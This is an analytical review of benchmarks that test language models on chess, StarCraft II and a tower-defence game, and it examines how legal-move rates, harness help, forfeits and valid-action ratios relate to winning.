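Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on chess to produce Qwen3-8B-Chess. They first had it imitate chess discussions and other models' good moves, then rewarded it for using the right format, choosing legal moves and matching one of Stockfish's top three choices. When the model was not given a list of legal moves, training raised its share of legal moves from 9.8% to 87.6%. With the list, the share fell slightly, so testing only with the list would have missed what the model learned about the rules.

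In full games, the same trained model seems to depend on the list much more. Without the list, legal moves fell from 99.6% of attempts to 69.3%, and illegal moves rose from 0.2% to 30.7%. Formatting didn't cause the drop, because the harness could read every reply in the games without the list.

The gap between 87.6% on single positions and 69.3% in games probably comes largely from retries. Judging from the average length of its games, the model made roughly 160 legal moves without the list, which at a rate of 69.3% means about 70 illegal attempts. It forfeited nine games, each after at least five failed attempts in the same position, so at least 45 of those illegal attempts came from nine positions. If only first attempts counted, the model's share of legal moves in games would be at least about 80%, much closer to its result on single positions.

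Kolasani and colleagues also varied what the harness provides, playing 30 games per configuration against the random opponent. On its low setting, o4-mini scored 73.3% with the standard harness and 96.7% when the prompt included the board and the list of legal moves, leaving moving as the only possible action. The same change raised Grok 3 Mini's score from 61.7% to 71.7%. The models themselves were unchanged, so the improvement came from not having to ask for information.

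The effect of removing the list is harder to interpret because the researchers also changed how the board was shown. The standard harness draws the board in Unicode chess symbols, which don't show which castling moves are still available. Without the list, the model would have had no way to know, so they replaced the drawing with FEN. The paper's main text reports that o4-mini improved from 73.3% to 86.7% with both changes. Switching to FEN while keeping the list raised the score to 95.0%, so the improvement doesn't show that the list was getting in the way.

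The fair comparison for o4-mini is therefore 95.0% with the list and 86.7% without it, as acknowledged in the paper's appendix. For Grok 3 Mini, it is 63.3% and 36.7%. Over 30 games, o4-mini's drop is only 2.5 points out of 30, which could easily be chance, while Grok 3 Mini's drop of 8 points is much harder to attribute to chance.

Some evidence suggests that giving strong models the list of legal moves can make them choose worse moves. Liu and colleagues tested models on 1,008 chess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move was correct. GPT-4.1 solved 7.2% with the list and 15.9% without it, and Gemini-2.5-Pro solved 14.0% with it and 19.9% without. Perhaps models given the list pick a plausible entry instead of analysing the position. Other models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B-Chess, did better with the list, so its effect varies by model.

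### Wins by forfeit

Qwen3-8B-Chess won 7 of 16 games in ChessArena with the list and 7 of 16 without it, so the effect of removing the list doesn't show up in the win count.

The tables of results show how the games ended:

| Model | List | Games | Wins | Wins by forfeit | Losses | Losses by forfeit | Draws | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Chess | Yes | 16 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1776 |
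| Qwen3-8B-Chess | No | 16 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1472 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Yes | 18 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1819 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | No | 28 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 11 | 0 | 1616 |
| GPT-4.1 (with reasoning allowed) | Yes | 182 | 54 | 20 | 44 | 12 | 84 | 1686 |
| GPT-4.1 (with reasoning allowed) | No | 106 | 67 | 53 | 38 | 34 | 1 | 1623 |

With the list, all seven of Qwen3-8B-Chess's wins were checkmates. Without the list, it again won seven games, all because the opponent ran out of retries, and it lost nine, all because it ran out of retries itself.

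Removing the list more than doubled the share of games GPT-4.1 won, from 30% to 63%, though its rating fell. Without the list, one player usually runs out of retries before the game can end in a draw, so most games that would have been drawn become wins for the other player.

A player can win by forfeit with very little chess skill. Suppose one player runs out of retries on 2% of its turns and its opponent does so on 4%. If nothing else ends the game first, the more reliable player wins about two thirds of the time, even if it plays terrible moves. A win by forfeit shows that a model kept finding legal moves for longer than its opponent, which is useful to know, but it is almost no evidence of good strategy.

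The random player benefited most from this because it never makes an illegal move and wins by forfeit when its opponent makes several. Of its 91 wins, 87 were forfeits. Liu and colleagues rated it 1524, above Qwen3-235B-A22B, which scored 1483 even though it had the list and is far larger than Qwen3-8B.

Ratings help because they account for opponents' strength, but they treat a forfeit and a checkmate as the same result. The best solution is to report the two kinds of win separately, as Liu and colleagues do. Another useful check is to play the models against an opponent that never forfeits. Maia-1100, a chess program that imitates human amateurs, won all 44 of its games against language models, 40 of them by checkmate.

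### Retries and the late game

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use the number of retries as a separate measure of reliability. This reveals errors that do not affect the result. The counts differ greatly between models:

| Model | Typical retries per game |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Fewer than 0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | Well below 1 |
| o3, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | About 0.5 to 1.7 |
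| Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 | More than 5, often more than 10 |

A caption in the paper calls these retries per turn, but the text calls them retries per game. The text must be right, since the harness allows only three retries per turn.

The models that needed many retries used only about 10–20% of them in the first half of the game. The rules contribute a little to this pattern, because a game that a model loses through illegal moves always ends with three retries on the last turn. But those three retries cannot explain most of the pattern when a model uses more than ten in a game.

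One common mistake was failing to answer a check. A player whose king is under attack has to move the king, capture the attacking piece or block the attack. Suppose a rook attacks the king along an open file, and the model advances a pawn on the far side of the board. The move follows the rules for how pawns move and may have been legal one turn earlier, but the rook's check makes it illegal.

This makes check a good test of whether a model tracks the whole position, because a model could apply the movement rules for each piece correctly and still fail. The harness reports only that the move was not legal, so a model that hasn't detected the attack may try another pawn move next. LLM CHESS gives slightly more help, because its error message includes the illegal move and repeats the position in FEN.

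Models also make more errors against stronger opponents. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that the same model's retry count varied considerably between opponents and was closely related to their strength. This may be because strong players give check more often and create more difficult positions. A weak model's retry count therefore partly reflects how badly the model is losing. To compare models' knowledge of the rules alone, researchers would need to give them all the same positions.

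Liu and colleagues found the opposite, with illegal moves falling from 5.4% of attempts in the first 40 moves of a game to 1.8% after move 160. They suggest that endgames are simpler because fewer pieces remain. Their data partly support this, since models made more illegal moves in positions with more than 30 legal options than in positions with fewer.

The two results are probably compatible. Most of the models in ChessArena had a list of legal moves, and copying a move from a short list is easier than from a long one. Models in Game Arena had to work out the legal moves themselves, so they lost the advantage of familiar openings as the game went on. The figures from Liu and colleagues also reflect a selection effect. A game reaches move 160 only if neither player has forfeited, so the unreliable models have mostly dropped out by then.

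### Memorised openings and remembered boards

Models are trained on an enormous number of chess games, most of which begin in one of a few familiar ways. A model can therefore play the first several moves correctly by repeating moves from those games. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues started the models from the normal starting position, the models all favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence.

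To see how much this mattered, the researchers ran a second tournament in which every game started from one of 20 popular openings, after each side had played one move. The rankings barely changed. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 1325 to 1253 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 1297 to 1263, on a scale where the weakest model scores zero. Most retries still came in the middle and late parts of the game.

This is good evidence that the rankings do not depend on a single opening, but much weaker evidence against memorisation in general, because the 20 openings are popular and the models were surely trained on many games that begin with them. Unusual middlegame positions would be a harder test.

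Liu and colleagues test memory differently, using a "blindfold" mode. The model gets the moves so far as a conversation, without the current board, and has to work out the position from them. If it forgets one capture, its later moves may be illegal.

Some reasoning models did much worse in this mode. In the test of single moves without the list, DeepSeek-R1's share of legal moves fell from 82.5% to 44.6%, and O3's fell from 98.0% to 86.9%. DeepSeek-R1's legal moves came an average of 72 turns into the conversation and its failures an average of 112 turns in, which suggests that it lost track of the pieces as the game got longer. When the researchers asked it to write out the board in 100 such positions, it got only 5 completely right.

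GPT-4.1 hardly changed, going from 71.6% to 72.7%. Liu and colleagues found that it mostly continued from the last move in the conversation, often by moving the same piece again. This shortcut helps it find a legal move, because the conversation gives the square where the piece landed and the piece is probably still there, but it is a poor way to play chess. Even without a list, the model can make a legal move by knowing about one piece and ignoring the rest, so its steady score doesn't mean that it remembered the board well.

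### Do illegal moves still separate the leading models?

Illegal moves can hardly explain any difference between the two best models in Game Arena, o3 and GPT-5.2, because both needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game. GPT-5.2 seems to have needed fewer retries than o3, but its rating was slightly lower, at 933 compared with 1009. The margins of error on those ratings overlap, so it isn't clear which model is stronger.

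The top and weakest models still differed in retries, but retries did not account for the whole gap between them. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate each player's chance of winning over the course of the game. The models were roughly level after the opening, and the stronger ones then gradually built an advantage with better moves. A weak model was therefore usually losing on the board as well as making more illegal moves.

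These results are from models available in February 2026. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, also reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess leaderboard at the start of that month, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation. The announcement does not include data on illegal moves. Newer models may well make even fewer illegal moves, in which case a legality score would be of little use for ranking the leading models, though it would still be useful for checking small models and new harnesses.

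### What chess leaves untested

A chess test that doesn't list the legal moves is a good way to find out whether an agent can keep track of fixed rules as the position changes. Each move alters what both sides can do next, and the harness can check every reply with certainty. The agent has to move on every turn, so it cannot get a perfect record by waiting. It can still shuffle its pieces until the game is drawn, as GPT-4 32K's results suggest.

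Whether a chess move is legal never depends on what a player has saved, spent or built. Chess also has no fog of war, and the prompt gives the complete position, so an agent never has to scout or guess where the enemy pieces are. An agent could make thousands of legal chess moves in a row and still order buildings in StarCraft II when it doesn't have enough resources for them.

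## StarCraft II tests of budgets and supply limits

Almost every order in StarCraft II uses up resources, unlike a move in chess. Text versions of the game test whether a model can keep track of the resources it uses while it builds an economy and an army. Researchers have run some of the same models with and without software that checks their orders, so readers can compare how often an agent's orders are valid with how often it wins.

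### Choosing from a menu or naming each unit

In TextStarCraft II, the model chooses from a menu of 72 actions for the Protoss. Wu and Hu reprint the menu, which has 19 actions for producing units, 15 for buildings, 26 for research and 12 others, including scouting, attacking, retreating and doing nothing. These are macro actions, meaning that the model chooses what to do and a script works out the details. If the model chooses "BUILD PYLON", the script picks a Probe and finds a free spot for the building.

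SC2Arena uses low-level commands instead. To build a Pylon, the model must write a JSON entry with the action's name, a Probe's ID number and a pair of map coordinates. In one example from Shen and colleagues, the player has seven soldiers, and the model orders Stalker 399 and Zealot 539 to attack Nexus 249.

When a model picks orders from a menu, an order can still fail because the player lacks minerals or supply, but the model cannot name a dead Probe or try to place a Pylon on top of another building. It can make both mistakes in SC2Arena, so the same valid action ratio is harder to achieve there, and ratios from the two environments are not directly comparable.

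Wins with the menu also depend more on scripts, because scripts handle the fighting. SC2Arena's companion agent, StarEvolve, uses scripts too, but relies on them less. Its scripts send workers to mine and make soldiers automatically attack the enemy with the least health first.

### How StarEvolve plans and checks its orders

Shen and colleagues released SC2Arena and StarEvolve in August 2025. StarEvolve splits each decision between two language models. A planner writes commands in ordinary language, such as "Build a Barracks", and an executor translates them into JSON. Each has a verifier that can send its work back with an explanation.

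The executor's verifier is the Python function described earlier, which checks syntax, parameters, costs and targets. The planner's verifier is another language model with a list of rules (24 for Protoss). Some rules set limits, such as that the commands together must not cost more than the player has, while others give strategic advice, such as training at least two Zealots for early defence. The harness includes many of the rules only when they apply. For example, it adds an instruction to build a Pylon immediately when supply runs low.

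Even with this help, a model can get supply wrong. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 was playing Protoss with 36 of 39 supply in use. Its prompt included an instruction to build a Pylon immediately and a rule allowing new Pylons only when unused supply was below seven. The planner wrote that a Pylon was "not urgent yet", even though it had also written that three supply remained and that the threshold was seven. The verifier, also DeepSeek-V3, caught the mistake, and the executor then received a plan that included a Pylon.

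That correction would improve the agent's supply block ratio, but the harness had detected the shortage, specified what to build and then prompted the model to check its own work.

### Valid actions and wins

Shen and colleagues tested StarEvolve against StarCraft II's built-in computer player at level 6, which they call "Harder", and level 7, the strongest level without unfair advantages. The opponent chose its style of play at random. Each model was to play 60 games per level, 20 with each race, against an opponent of the same race.

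These are the results at level 6:

| Model | Valid action ratio | Games won | Average length of a win | Supply block ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.8% | 55.0% | 812 seconds | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0% | 45.0% | 477 seconds | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.5% | 72.9% | 382 seconds | 2.8% |

Qwen3-8B issued valid actions far more reliably than Qwen2.5-7B but won fewer games, 27 against 33. The difference in validity is much too large to be due to chance. But if the two models were equally good at winning, a gap in wins at least this large would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons.

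The 95% confidence intervals for the win rates, calculated from the number of games, run from about 42% to 67% for Qwen2.5-7B, 33% to 58% for Qwen3-8B and 60% to 83% for DeepSeek-V3. Qwen3-8B's true win rate could plausibly be much lower than Qwen2.5-7B's, or up to about eight percentage points higher. The 25 extra points of validity are therefore unlikely to have greatly improved the win rate, though these results do not show that validity is useless.

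DeepSeek-V3 had the highest validity and the most wins. It is also a far larger model and probably has more knowledge of strategy, so its valid actions may not be the reason it won.

Validity tracks how quickly a model wins better than how often it wins. Qwen2.5-7B took more than twice as long to win as DeepSeek-V3, and the three models ranked the same way at level 7. This may be because an invalid order usually delays the agent without ruining its game. When the player has more than 170 minerals, the harness prompts the agent for a new decision about every 1.5 seconds of game time, so the agent can soon try again. A built-in opponent may be too weak to take advantage of the delay.

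### What the verifiers and the planner contribute

To find out which parts of StarEvolve mattered, Shen and colleagues removed the verifiers, the planner or both, and had Qwen2.5-7B play level 7 again. With 60 games per version, the results were:

| Verifiers | Planner | Valid action ratio | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 48.0% | 55.0% |
| Yes | No | 50.6% | 40.0% |
| No | Yes | 18.6% | 36.7% |
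| No | No | 20.8% | 1.7% |

Adding the verifiers more than doubled the valid action ratio, and the agent won more games. This is the paper's best evidence that checking orders helps an agent win.

Without verifiers, adding the planner increased wins from 1 game to 22, while the valid action ratio stayed at about 20%. An agent can therefore win many more games without issuing a larger share of valid orders. The planner presumably helped by giving the executor something sensible to attempt.

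The reason the verifiers increased wins is less clear. Removing them took away both the Python function and the language model that checked the plan against strategic advice. If that model's feedback led the planner to train more Stalkers and the agent then won, the improvement had little to do with legality. Testing the Python function on its own would have helped separate the two effects.

The text that describes the game lists units next to their neighbours and merges the mining workers into one entry. Shen and colleagues also tested removing both features, which reduced wins from 55.0% to 46.7% and valid actions from 47.8% to 45.1%. They call the decline significant, but a difference of five wins in 60 games could easily be chance.

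### Training on winning games

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on selected examples, had a large effect on how often the model's actions were valid. Shen and colleagues took 2,396 examples from 72 winning games. They scored each action by what happened over the next 30 seconds, including changes in the value of the player's units and buildings and in the numbers of soldiers and workers, and kept the higher-scoring actions.

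After training on these examples, Qwen2.5-7B's results changed as follows:

| Opponent | Valid action ratio | Games won | Supply block ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 6 | 47.8% → 85.5% | 55.0% → 71.7% | 4.8% → 4.6% |
| Level 7 | 48.0% → 84.6% | 55.0% → 73.3% | 5.9% → 5.2% |

After training, the model won 87 of 120 games across both levels, up from 66, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. It also won about twice as fast and used about 40% fewer tokens per decision. Time at the supply cap hardly changed, perhaps because the harness's warnings about low supply had already prevented most supply blocks.

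When Shen and colleagues trained the model on winning games without selecting actions by score, it did no better than the untrained model, winning 41.7% of its games with 51.5% valid actions. They describe this as a test of 20 Terran games, but 20 games can't produce a 41.7% win rate, so the sample size is uncertain.

The paper presents the training as self-improvement but also mentions distilling data from stronger models such as DeepSeek, so Qwen2.5-7B may have improved partly by imitating them.

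### Predicting the next five seconds

A checker can alert an agent when it lacks the resources for an order, but it can't determine whether the order is a good idea. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues tried to help with both problems by showing the agent a prediction of what its orders would do.

The predictor, StarWM, is a version of Qwen3-8B trained on about 50,000 examples from a scripted player's games. Each example gives the situation, the player's orders over the next five seconds and the situation that followed. In a real game, a second language model proposes orders, and StarWM predicts what the player will see five seconds later if it follows them. The second model then gets the prediction and a checklist, and can keep or change its orders. The complete system is called StarWM-Agent.

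StarWM is good at predicting the player's own economy. Its average error in predicting construction and training progress was 0.4 percentage points, compared with 25 for a baseline that assumed nothing would change. It was slightly worse than that baseline at predicting where enemy units and buildings would be, because the fog of war hides most of what the opponent does. Its predictions should therefore be more useful for managing a budget than for anticipating an attack.

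In the supply-depot example from earlier, a Terran player at 1:02 has 145 minerals, 18 unused supply and an idle Command Center, the Terran headquarters. The model proposes a supply depot for 100 minerals. StarWM predicts that at 1:07 the player will have 50 minerals, a depot that is 23% complete and still 18 unused supply. The model drops this plan and instead trains an SCV, a Terran worker, for 50 minerals.

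This is a better use of the money, but the prediction may not have been necessary. The model's original prompt already had a rule against building a depot when seven or more supply were unused. The checklist also included an instruction to train workers at an idle Command Center, and the current position showed the idle building and the unused supply.

Zhang and colleagues ran their tests in SC2Arena, with Terran against Terran and 20 games per condition. This table compares each model playing alone with the same model in StarWM-Agent:

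| Opponent | Model | Games won out of 20 | Supply block ratio | Valid action ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 5 | Qwen3-8B | 0 → 2 | 63.6% → 5.4% | 17.9% → 86.3% |
| Level 5 | Qwen3-32B | 4 → 10 | 25.5% → 6.1% | 41.3% → 85.6% |
| Level 6 | Qwen3-8B | 1 → 2 | 58.3% → 10.6% | 28.0% → 82.4% |
| Level 6 | Qwen3-32B | 5 → 8 | 21.4% → 5.9% | 55.5% → 84.0% |
| Level 7 | Qwen3-8B | 0 → 4 | 58.7% → 5.5% | 25.3% → 82.1% |
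| Level 7 | Qwen3-32B | 4 → 10 | 16.4% → 5.4% | 61.6% → 82.0% |

On its own, Qwen3-8B spent more than half of each game unable to produce units because it had reached its supply cap. StarWM-Agent nearly eliminated this problem.

Most of the improvement came from the review and its checklist. At level 7, a version of the 8B agent that reviewed its orders without any prediction cut its supply block ratio from 58.7% to 9.2%, and adding StarWM reduced it further to 5.5%. The review alone accounts for about 93% of the total reduction and about the same share of the increase in valid actions. Its effect on supply blocks makes sense, because the checklist includes an instruction to build a supply depot when unused supply is below three. Supply depots made up 45% of the commands that the 32B agent added when it revised its orders.

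Predictions may matter more than a review for winning. The 8B agent won 0 of 20 games without a review, 1 with a review, 2 with predictions from an untrained Qwen3-8B and 4 with predictions from StarWM. The three-win difference between the review and StarWM could be chance.

Zhang and colleagues extended one comparison to 100 games. Against level 7, Qwen3-8B won 5 games alone and 23 with the full system, which is strong evidence that the system helps. They did not run 100 games with the review alone, so the result doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

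The longer test also makes the size of the improvement in validity less certain. Qwen3-8B alone had a valid action ratio of 48.7% over 100 games, compared with 25.3% in the original 20. Since the 100 games include those 20, the ratio in the other 80 must have averaged about 55%. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain such a large difference, and the paper gives no reason for it. The increase from 49% to 84% over 100 games is a safer estimate of the effect than the increase from 25% to 82% in the first 20.

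### Equally valid agents that win at different rates

Comparing the two model sizes is more informative about validity than any single before-and-after result. With StarWM, the 8B and 32B agents had almost the same valid action ratios, between 82% and 86%, and their supply block ratios were close except at level 6. Yet across the three levels, the 8B agent won 8 of 60 games and the 32B agent won 28.

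The 32B model won 13 of 60 games without any predictions or review, with only 41% to 62% of its actions valid. It was at least as successful as the 8B agent with the full system, even though the 8B agent's actions were valid far more often.

The 8B agent with StarWM and the 32B agent could both keep within their budgets, and the difference between them seems to lie in the fighting. Zhang and colleagues measured the value of the enemy soldiers each agent killed as a percentage of the value of those it lost. Against level 7, the 8B agent scored 20% and the 32B agent 51%.

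*Orak* reports a similar result for small models. Fine-tuning improved two small Llama models in several video games, largely because they learned to produce valid actions more reliably, but they still won no games of StarCraft II.

Validity still matters, because an agent whose orders nearly all fail cannot build an army. Qwen2.5-7B won only one of 60 games when it had neither a planner nor verifiers. But once enough orders succeed to keep the economy growing, improving validity further seems to matter less than what the agent chooses to do.

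### Reusing a scripted player's victories

Another way to help an agent is to give it records of successful play. Wu and Hu did this with EpicStar, which plays TextStarCraft II as the Protoss against the Zerg. They had a scripted bot play against levels 6 and 7, kept five of its victories and stored 4,592 moments from them, each with the time, the game state and the bot's action.

During a game, EpicStar looks up moments from the same time in the recorded games, selects the three most similar to the current state and repeats the action from the closest. Every so often, the language model proposes three actions based on the current situation and a description of the strategy in the recorded games. EpicStar holds these in a queue until the recorded action is to do nothing.

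The win rates were as follows, with the original TextStarCraft II agent for comparison:

| Agent | Model | Won at level 5 | Won at level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.0% | 8.3% |
| Original agent | GPT-4 Turbo | 60.0% | Not tested |
| EpicStar | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.5% | 15.0% |
| EpicStar | GPT-4 Turbo | 75.0% | Not tested |
| EpicStar | GPT-4o-mini | 67.5% | 30.0% |
| EpicStar | GPT-4o | 65.0% | 27.5% |

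EpicStar played 40 games per condition, except with GPT-4 Turbo, where it played 20. When both agents use the same model, EpicStar's advantage over the original agent is small enough to be due to chance. The two agents also didn't play under identical conditions, because Wu and Hu took the original agent's win rates from the earlier study without replaying its games and removed some routines from the attack and defence scripts. EpicStar used far fewer tokens, about 75,000 per game with GPT-4o-mini, compared with about 518,000 for the original agent.

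The most informative test removed the language model's own proposals. With GPT-4o-mini, wins fell from 27 of 40 games to 24 at level 5, and from 12 to 7 at level 6. In the published algorithm, the model's actions enter the game only through these proposals, so the reduced version appears to do little more than replay the bot's actions. It still won 60% of its games at level 5, the same share as the original agent with GPT-4 Turbo.

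The reduced version also spent less time at the supply cap. Its population block ratio was 6.0% at level 5 and 5.2% at level 6, compared with 12.1% and 10.9% for the full agent. Part of the difference may arise because EpicStar does not accept surrender, which distorts the ratio more for an agent that wins more often. The model's extra orders may also have used up supply faster than the recorded Pylons could add it. Either way, the bot was mainly responsible for the good supply management in these games.

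### Win rates from very few games

A win is a clear result, but it gives a researcher only one piece of information from a game that may last 15 minutes. *Orak*, which scores StarCraft II by win rate against the built-in player, shows what this means with a small sample. Judging from the averages and their spread, each model played four games:

| Player | Games won |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 of 4 |
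| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 of 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5 | 1 of 4 |
| o3-mini | 1 of 4 |
| Human novices | 1 of 3 |

This does not establish that GPT-4o-mini is better at StarCraft II than GPT-5, or that most of the models are better than a human novice. The eight Llama, Qwen and Minitron models in the same test lost every game, so the win rate cannot show which came closest to winning.

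The models also played one another, one game per pair. Minitron-8B was among the better performers, although it had never beaten the built-in player. This could be luck, or playing well against other language models may take different skills.

A graded score would give more information about each game than a win or loss alone. One option is the agent's army supply minus the opponent's at a fixed time, which would distinguish a narrow defeat from a hopeless one. An agent could score well by building a large army and never attacking, so the measure would work best as a supplement to the win rate.

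### How much of the result belongs to the model

The same language model can look incompetent or fairly good depending on what surrounds it. Here is Qwen3-8B against level 6 in three harnesses, with its option to reason at length switched off each time:

| Harness | Valid action ratio | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| A single request for orders | 28.0% | 1 of 20 |
| StarWM-Agent | 82.4% | 2 of 20 |
| StarEvolve | 73.0% | 27 of 60 |

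The StarEvolve games used all three races and a smaller map, while the other games used only the Terrans, so the harness may not explain the whole difference. Still, the agent with the highest rate of valid actions won far less often than StarEvolve, which gave the same model much more guidance through its planner and strategic rules.

Some kinds of help leave more decisions to the model than others. When the Python function reports that the player lacks the resources for all its orders, the model still has to decide which one to drop. When the model receives a prediction, it still has to work out what the future state means for its plan. An instruction to immediately build a Pylon, or a recorded action from a winning game, gives the model the answer. A low supply block ratio is therefore decent evidence of the model's own competence if the harness only reported errors, but weak evidence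 if the harness also said when to build supply.

Qwen2.5-7B's valid action ratio without verifiers, about 20%, is the best available measure of how well it could follow the rules and keep to a budget by itself. Training probably improved that ability by building the knowledge into the model. But Shen and colleagues measured the trained model's 85% ratio only with the verifiers in place. Testing it without them would show how much it had learned to do unaided.

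These considerations matter less if the goal is only a program that plays StarCraft II. In that case, the right thing to measure is the complete system, including its checkers.

### Small models, weak opponents and a paused clock

Most of these results come from small or old models. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B were small even when the researchers tested them, and the newest model in EpicStar was GPT-4o. Their trouble with prices and supply is weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would handle them.

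The built-in opponents are also fairly weak. Wu and Hu estimate that level 5 plays like a human in the middle of the Silver league and level 7 like one near the bottom of Gold, with several leagues above that. An agent can waste many orders and still beat such an opponent, so these games may understate how much valid orders would matter against an opponent who exploited every delay. Shen and colleagues had agents play one another, but with only five games per pairing for each race.

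The level names have also caused some confusion. Wu and Hu use "Harder" for level 5, while Shen and colleagues use it for level 6, so the level number is a safer guide than the name. Shen and colleagues report that StarEvolve, playing Protoss against Zerg, won 85% of games against level 7 before training and 95% after it, compared with 8.3% for the original TextStarCraft II agent. But Wu and Hu report that the older agent's 8.3% came from games against level 6, so the comparison probably mixes two different opponents.

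The StarWM tests pause the game while the agent decides, which is their most artificial feature. StarWM predicts five seconds ahead, but the 8B agent takes more than twice that long to make a decision. If the game kept running, the predicted moment would pass before the agent could act. A version that also summarized recent events won 7 of 20 games against level 7, the best result for the 8B model, and took 14.9 seconds per decision.

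JEV-Star avoids some of these limits because the clock keeps running and a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, sets the plan that JEV carries out. Ma and colleagues report one win at level 5, one at level 6 and two at level 7, at an average cost of $3.71 per game.

JEV also played without the planner, choosing only from actions that the harness had already checked. It failed to beat level 2 within the 20-minute limit. This is not a clean test of planning, because the system with GPT-6 also had improvements to other parts of the interface, and JEV played only one full game without the planner. But invalid orders are unlikely to explain the failure.

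The same distinction appears in JEV-Star's small battles, which have no economy to manage. Each unit was limited to legal moves, attacks and other actions, but the system with GPT-6 still lost 98 of 105 battles.

The full system also lost its only game against level 8, where the built-in player has an unfair advantage in what it can see. After five minutes, the agent's army was worth 900 resources and the opponent's 1,525. The agent never ordered an attack and lost at 10:14.

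## Feasible plans and useful actions in other resource games

JEV-Star's defeats show that an agent can issue only valid orders and still lose. It is hard to tell which orders caused a loss in StarCraft II because hundreds of them overlap and the opponent reacts to the agent. Results are easier to trace to a single purchase in simpler resource games.

### A tower-defence game with one currency

In a tower-defence game, enemies walk along fixed roads towards the player's base, and the player builds towers beside the roads to stop them. *TowerMind* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game of this kind for testing language models. The designers set the waves of enemies in advance, so no opponent adapts to the player. The base starts with 20 health and loses one point for each enemy that reaches it. The score is the health lost, written as a negative number, so it ranges from −20 to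 0.

Gold is the only currency. An Archer Tower costs 120 and shoots one enemy at a time, on the ground or in the air. A Magician Tower costs 110 and damages ground enemies that cross a small area. A Knight Tower produces soldiers. Coins appear at random places on the map, and the player has to send soldiers or the hero, a single strong unit, to pick them up before they vanish. Fog drifts across the map, hiding whatever is under it and stopping the player's towers there from firing.

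Each action consists of a horizontal position, a vertical position and one of 12 types. The player can:

- build any of the three towers
- upgrade a tower, sell it or display its range
- reposition a Knight Tower's soldiers, or call in free reinforcements
- move the hero, use the hero's fire attack or buy the hero more health
- do nothing

The model chooses one action for every 0.32 seconds of game time. Towers can stand only on marked tower points, and a building order has to land within a square centered on the point, with sides 0.5 units long. For a tower point at (−1.52, 0.90), an order at (−1.30, 1.10) succeeds if the player has enough gold. An order at (−1.20, 0.90) has no effect because it falls outside the square.

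The next prompt includes a code for the reason, such as too little gold, a tower already on the spot or a dead hero. The model cannot retry the turn, but its next turn comes a third of a second later.

### Valid actions and effective play

Wang and colleagues compared seven models with five people who had experience of tower-defence games and 13 hours of practice on other levels. On average, 96% of these players' actions were valid, and 1.16 enemies per level got past them. The models had no practice, and their prompts included only the last three steps.

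This table gives each model's average over five levels, with five games per level. On both measures, 100% matches the experts and 0% is the worst possible result:

| Model | Valid actions, text only | Score, text only | Valid actions, with screenshot | Score, with screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85% | 38% | 82% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 33% | 75% | 42% |
| Gemini | 87% | 27% | 77% | 30% |
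| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 70% | 21% | 63% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 32% | 21% | 35% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 24% | 5% | 18% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4% | 0% | 9% | 1% |

The paper's main text attributes these figures to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its appendix lists them under Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the version is uncertain.

The percentages are easier to understand as numbers of enemies. On the easiest level, GPT-4.1 with text alone let about 8 enemies through, while the experts let through none on average. On the hardest level, GPT-4.1 let about 19 through, while the experts let through 3.4.

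Wang and colleagues point out that the models are much closer to the experts on valid actions than on score. They conclude that the models mostly understand the rules and the current state but choose actions that do little to achieve the goal. They compare this to answers that are technically correct but unhelpful.

The comparison of the two gaps is weaker evidence than it looks, because a player that acts at random scores 0% but has a valid action ratio of 24%. Three of the 12 action types (doing nothing, moving the hero and using the hero's attack) almost always succeed while the hero is alive, and a random player picks one of them a quarter of the time. The conclusion still holds after adjusting for this, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet closes about 80% of the gap between random play and the experts on valid actions, compared with 38% on score. However, a small shortage of valid actions at the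 wrong moment could still lose a player many points.

Qwen2.5-VL 7B had far fewer valid actions than the random player. The random player knows none of the rules, so this gap can't come from the model knowing less. The model probably kept attempting actions that are allowed only under certain conditions, such as building towers. Wang and colleagues treat invalid actions as a sign of hallucination, meaning output that conflicts with the facts. Under that interpretation, the random player hallucinates less than Qwen2.5-VL 7B, even though it picks actions blindly.

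As in StarCraft II, an agent that only waited would have a perfect valid action ratio, and it would almost certainly lose the base.

Across the seven models, the correlation between valid action ratio and score is about 0.9 for the text-only averages in the table, largely because the smallest models did badly on both. But Llama 3.2 90B matched the score of Qwen2.5-VL 72B with less than half its share of valid actions, so the ratio is a poor guide to an individual model's score.

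Adding a screenshot moved valid actions and score in opposite directions for five of the seven models. GPT-4.1's valid actions fell by 11 points, well beyond the margin of error, while its score rose by 9. Wang and colleagues conclude that images help most models play better. GPT-4.1's rise in score could be chance, since it is about as large as its margin of error, but the model shows no sign of having played worse despite making more invalid actions.

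### Towers out of range and other wasted actions

The game records are better evidence that valid actions can be useless. In two of the game's levels, Wang and colleagues included tower points too far from the road for a tower to hit any enemy. The models consistently built on them, although the prompt gave the road's coordinates and every tower's range.

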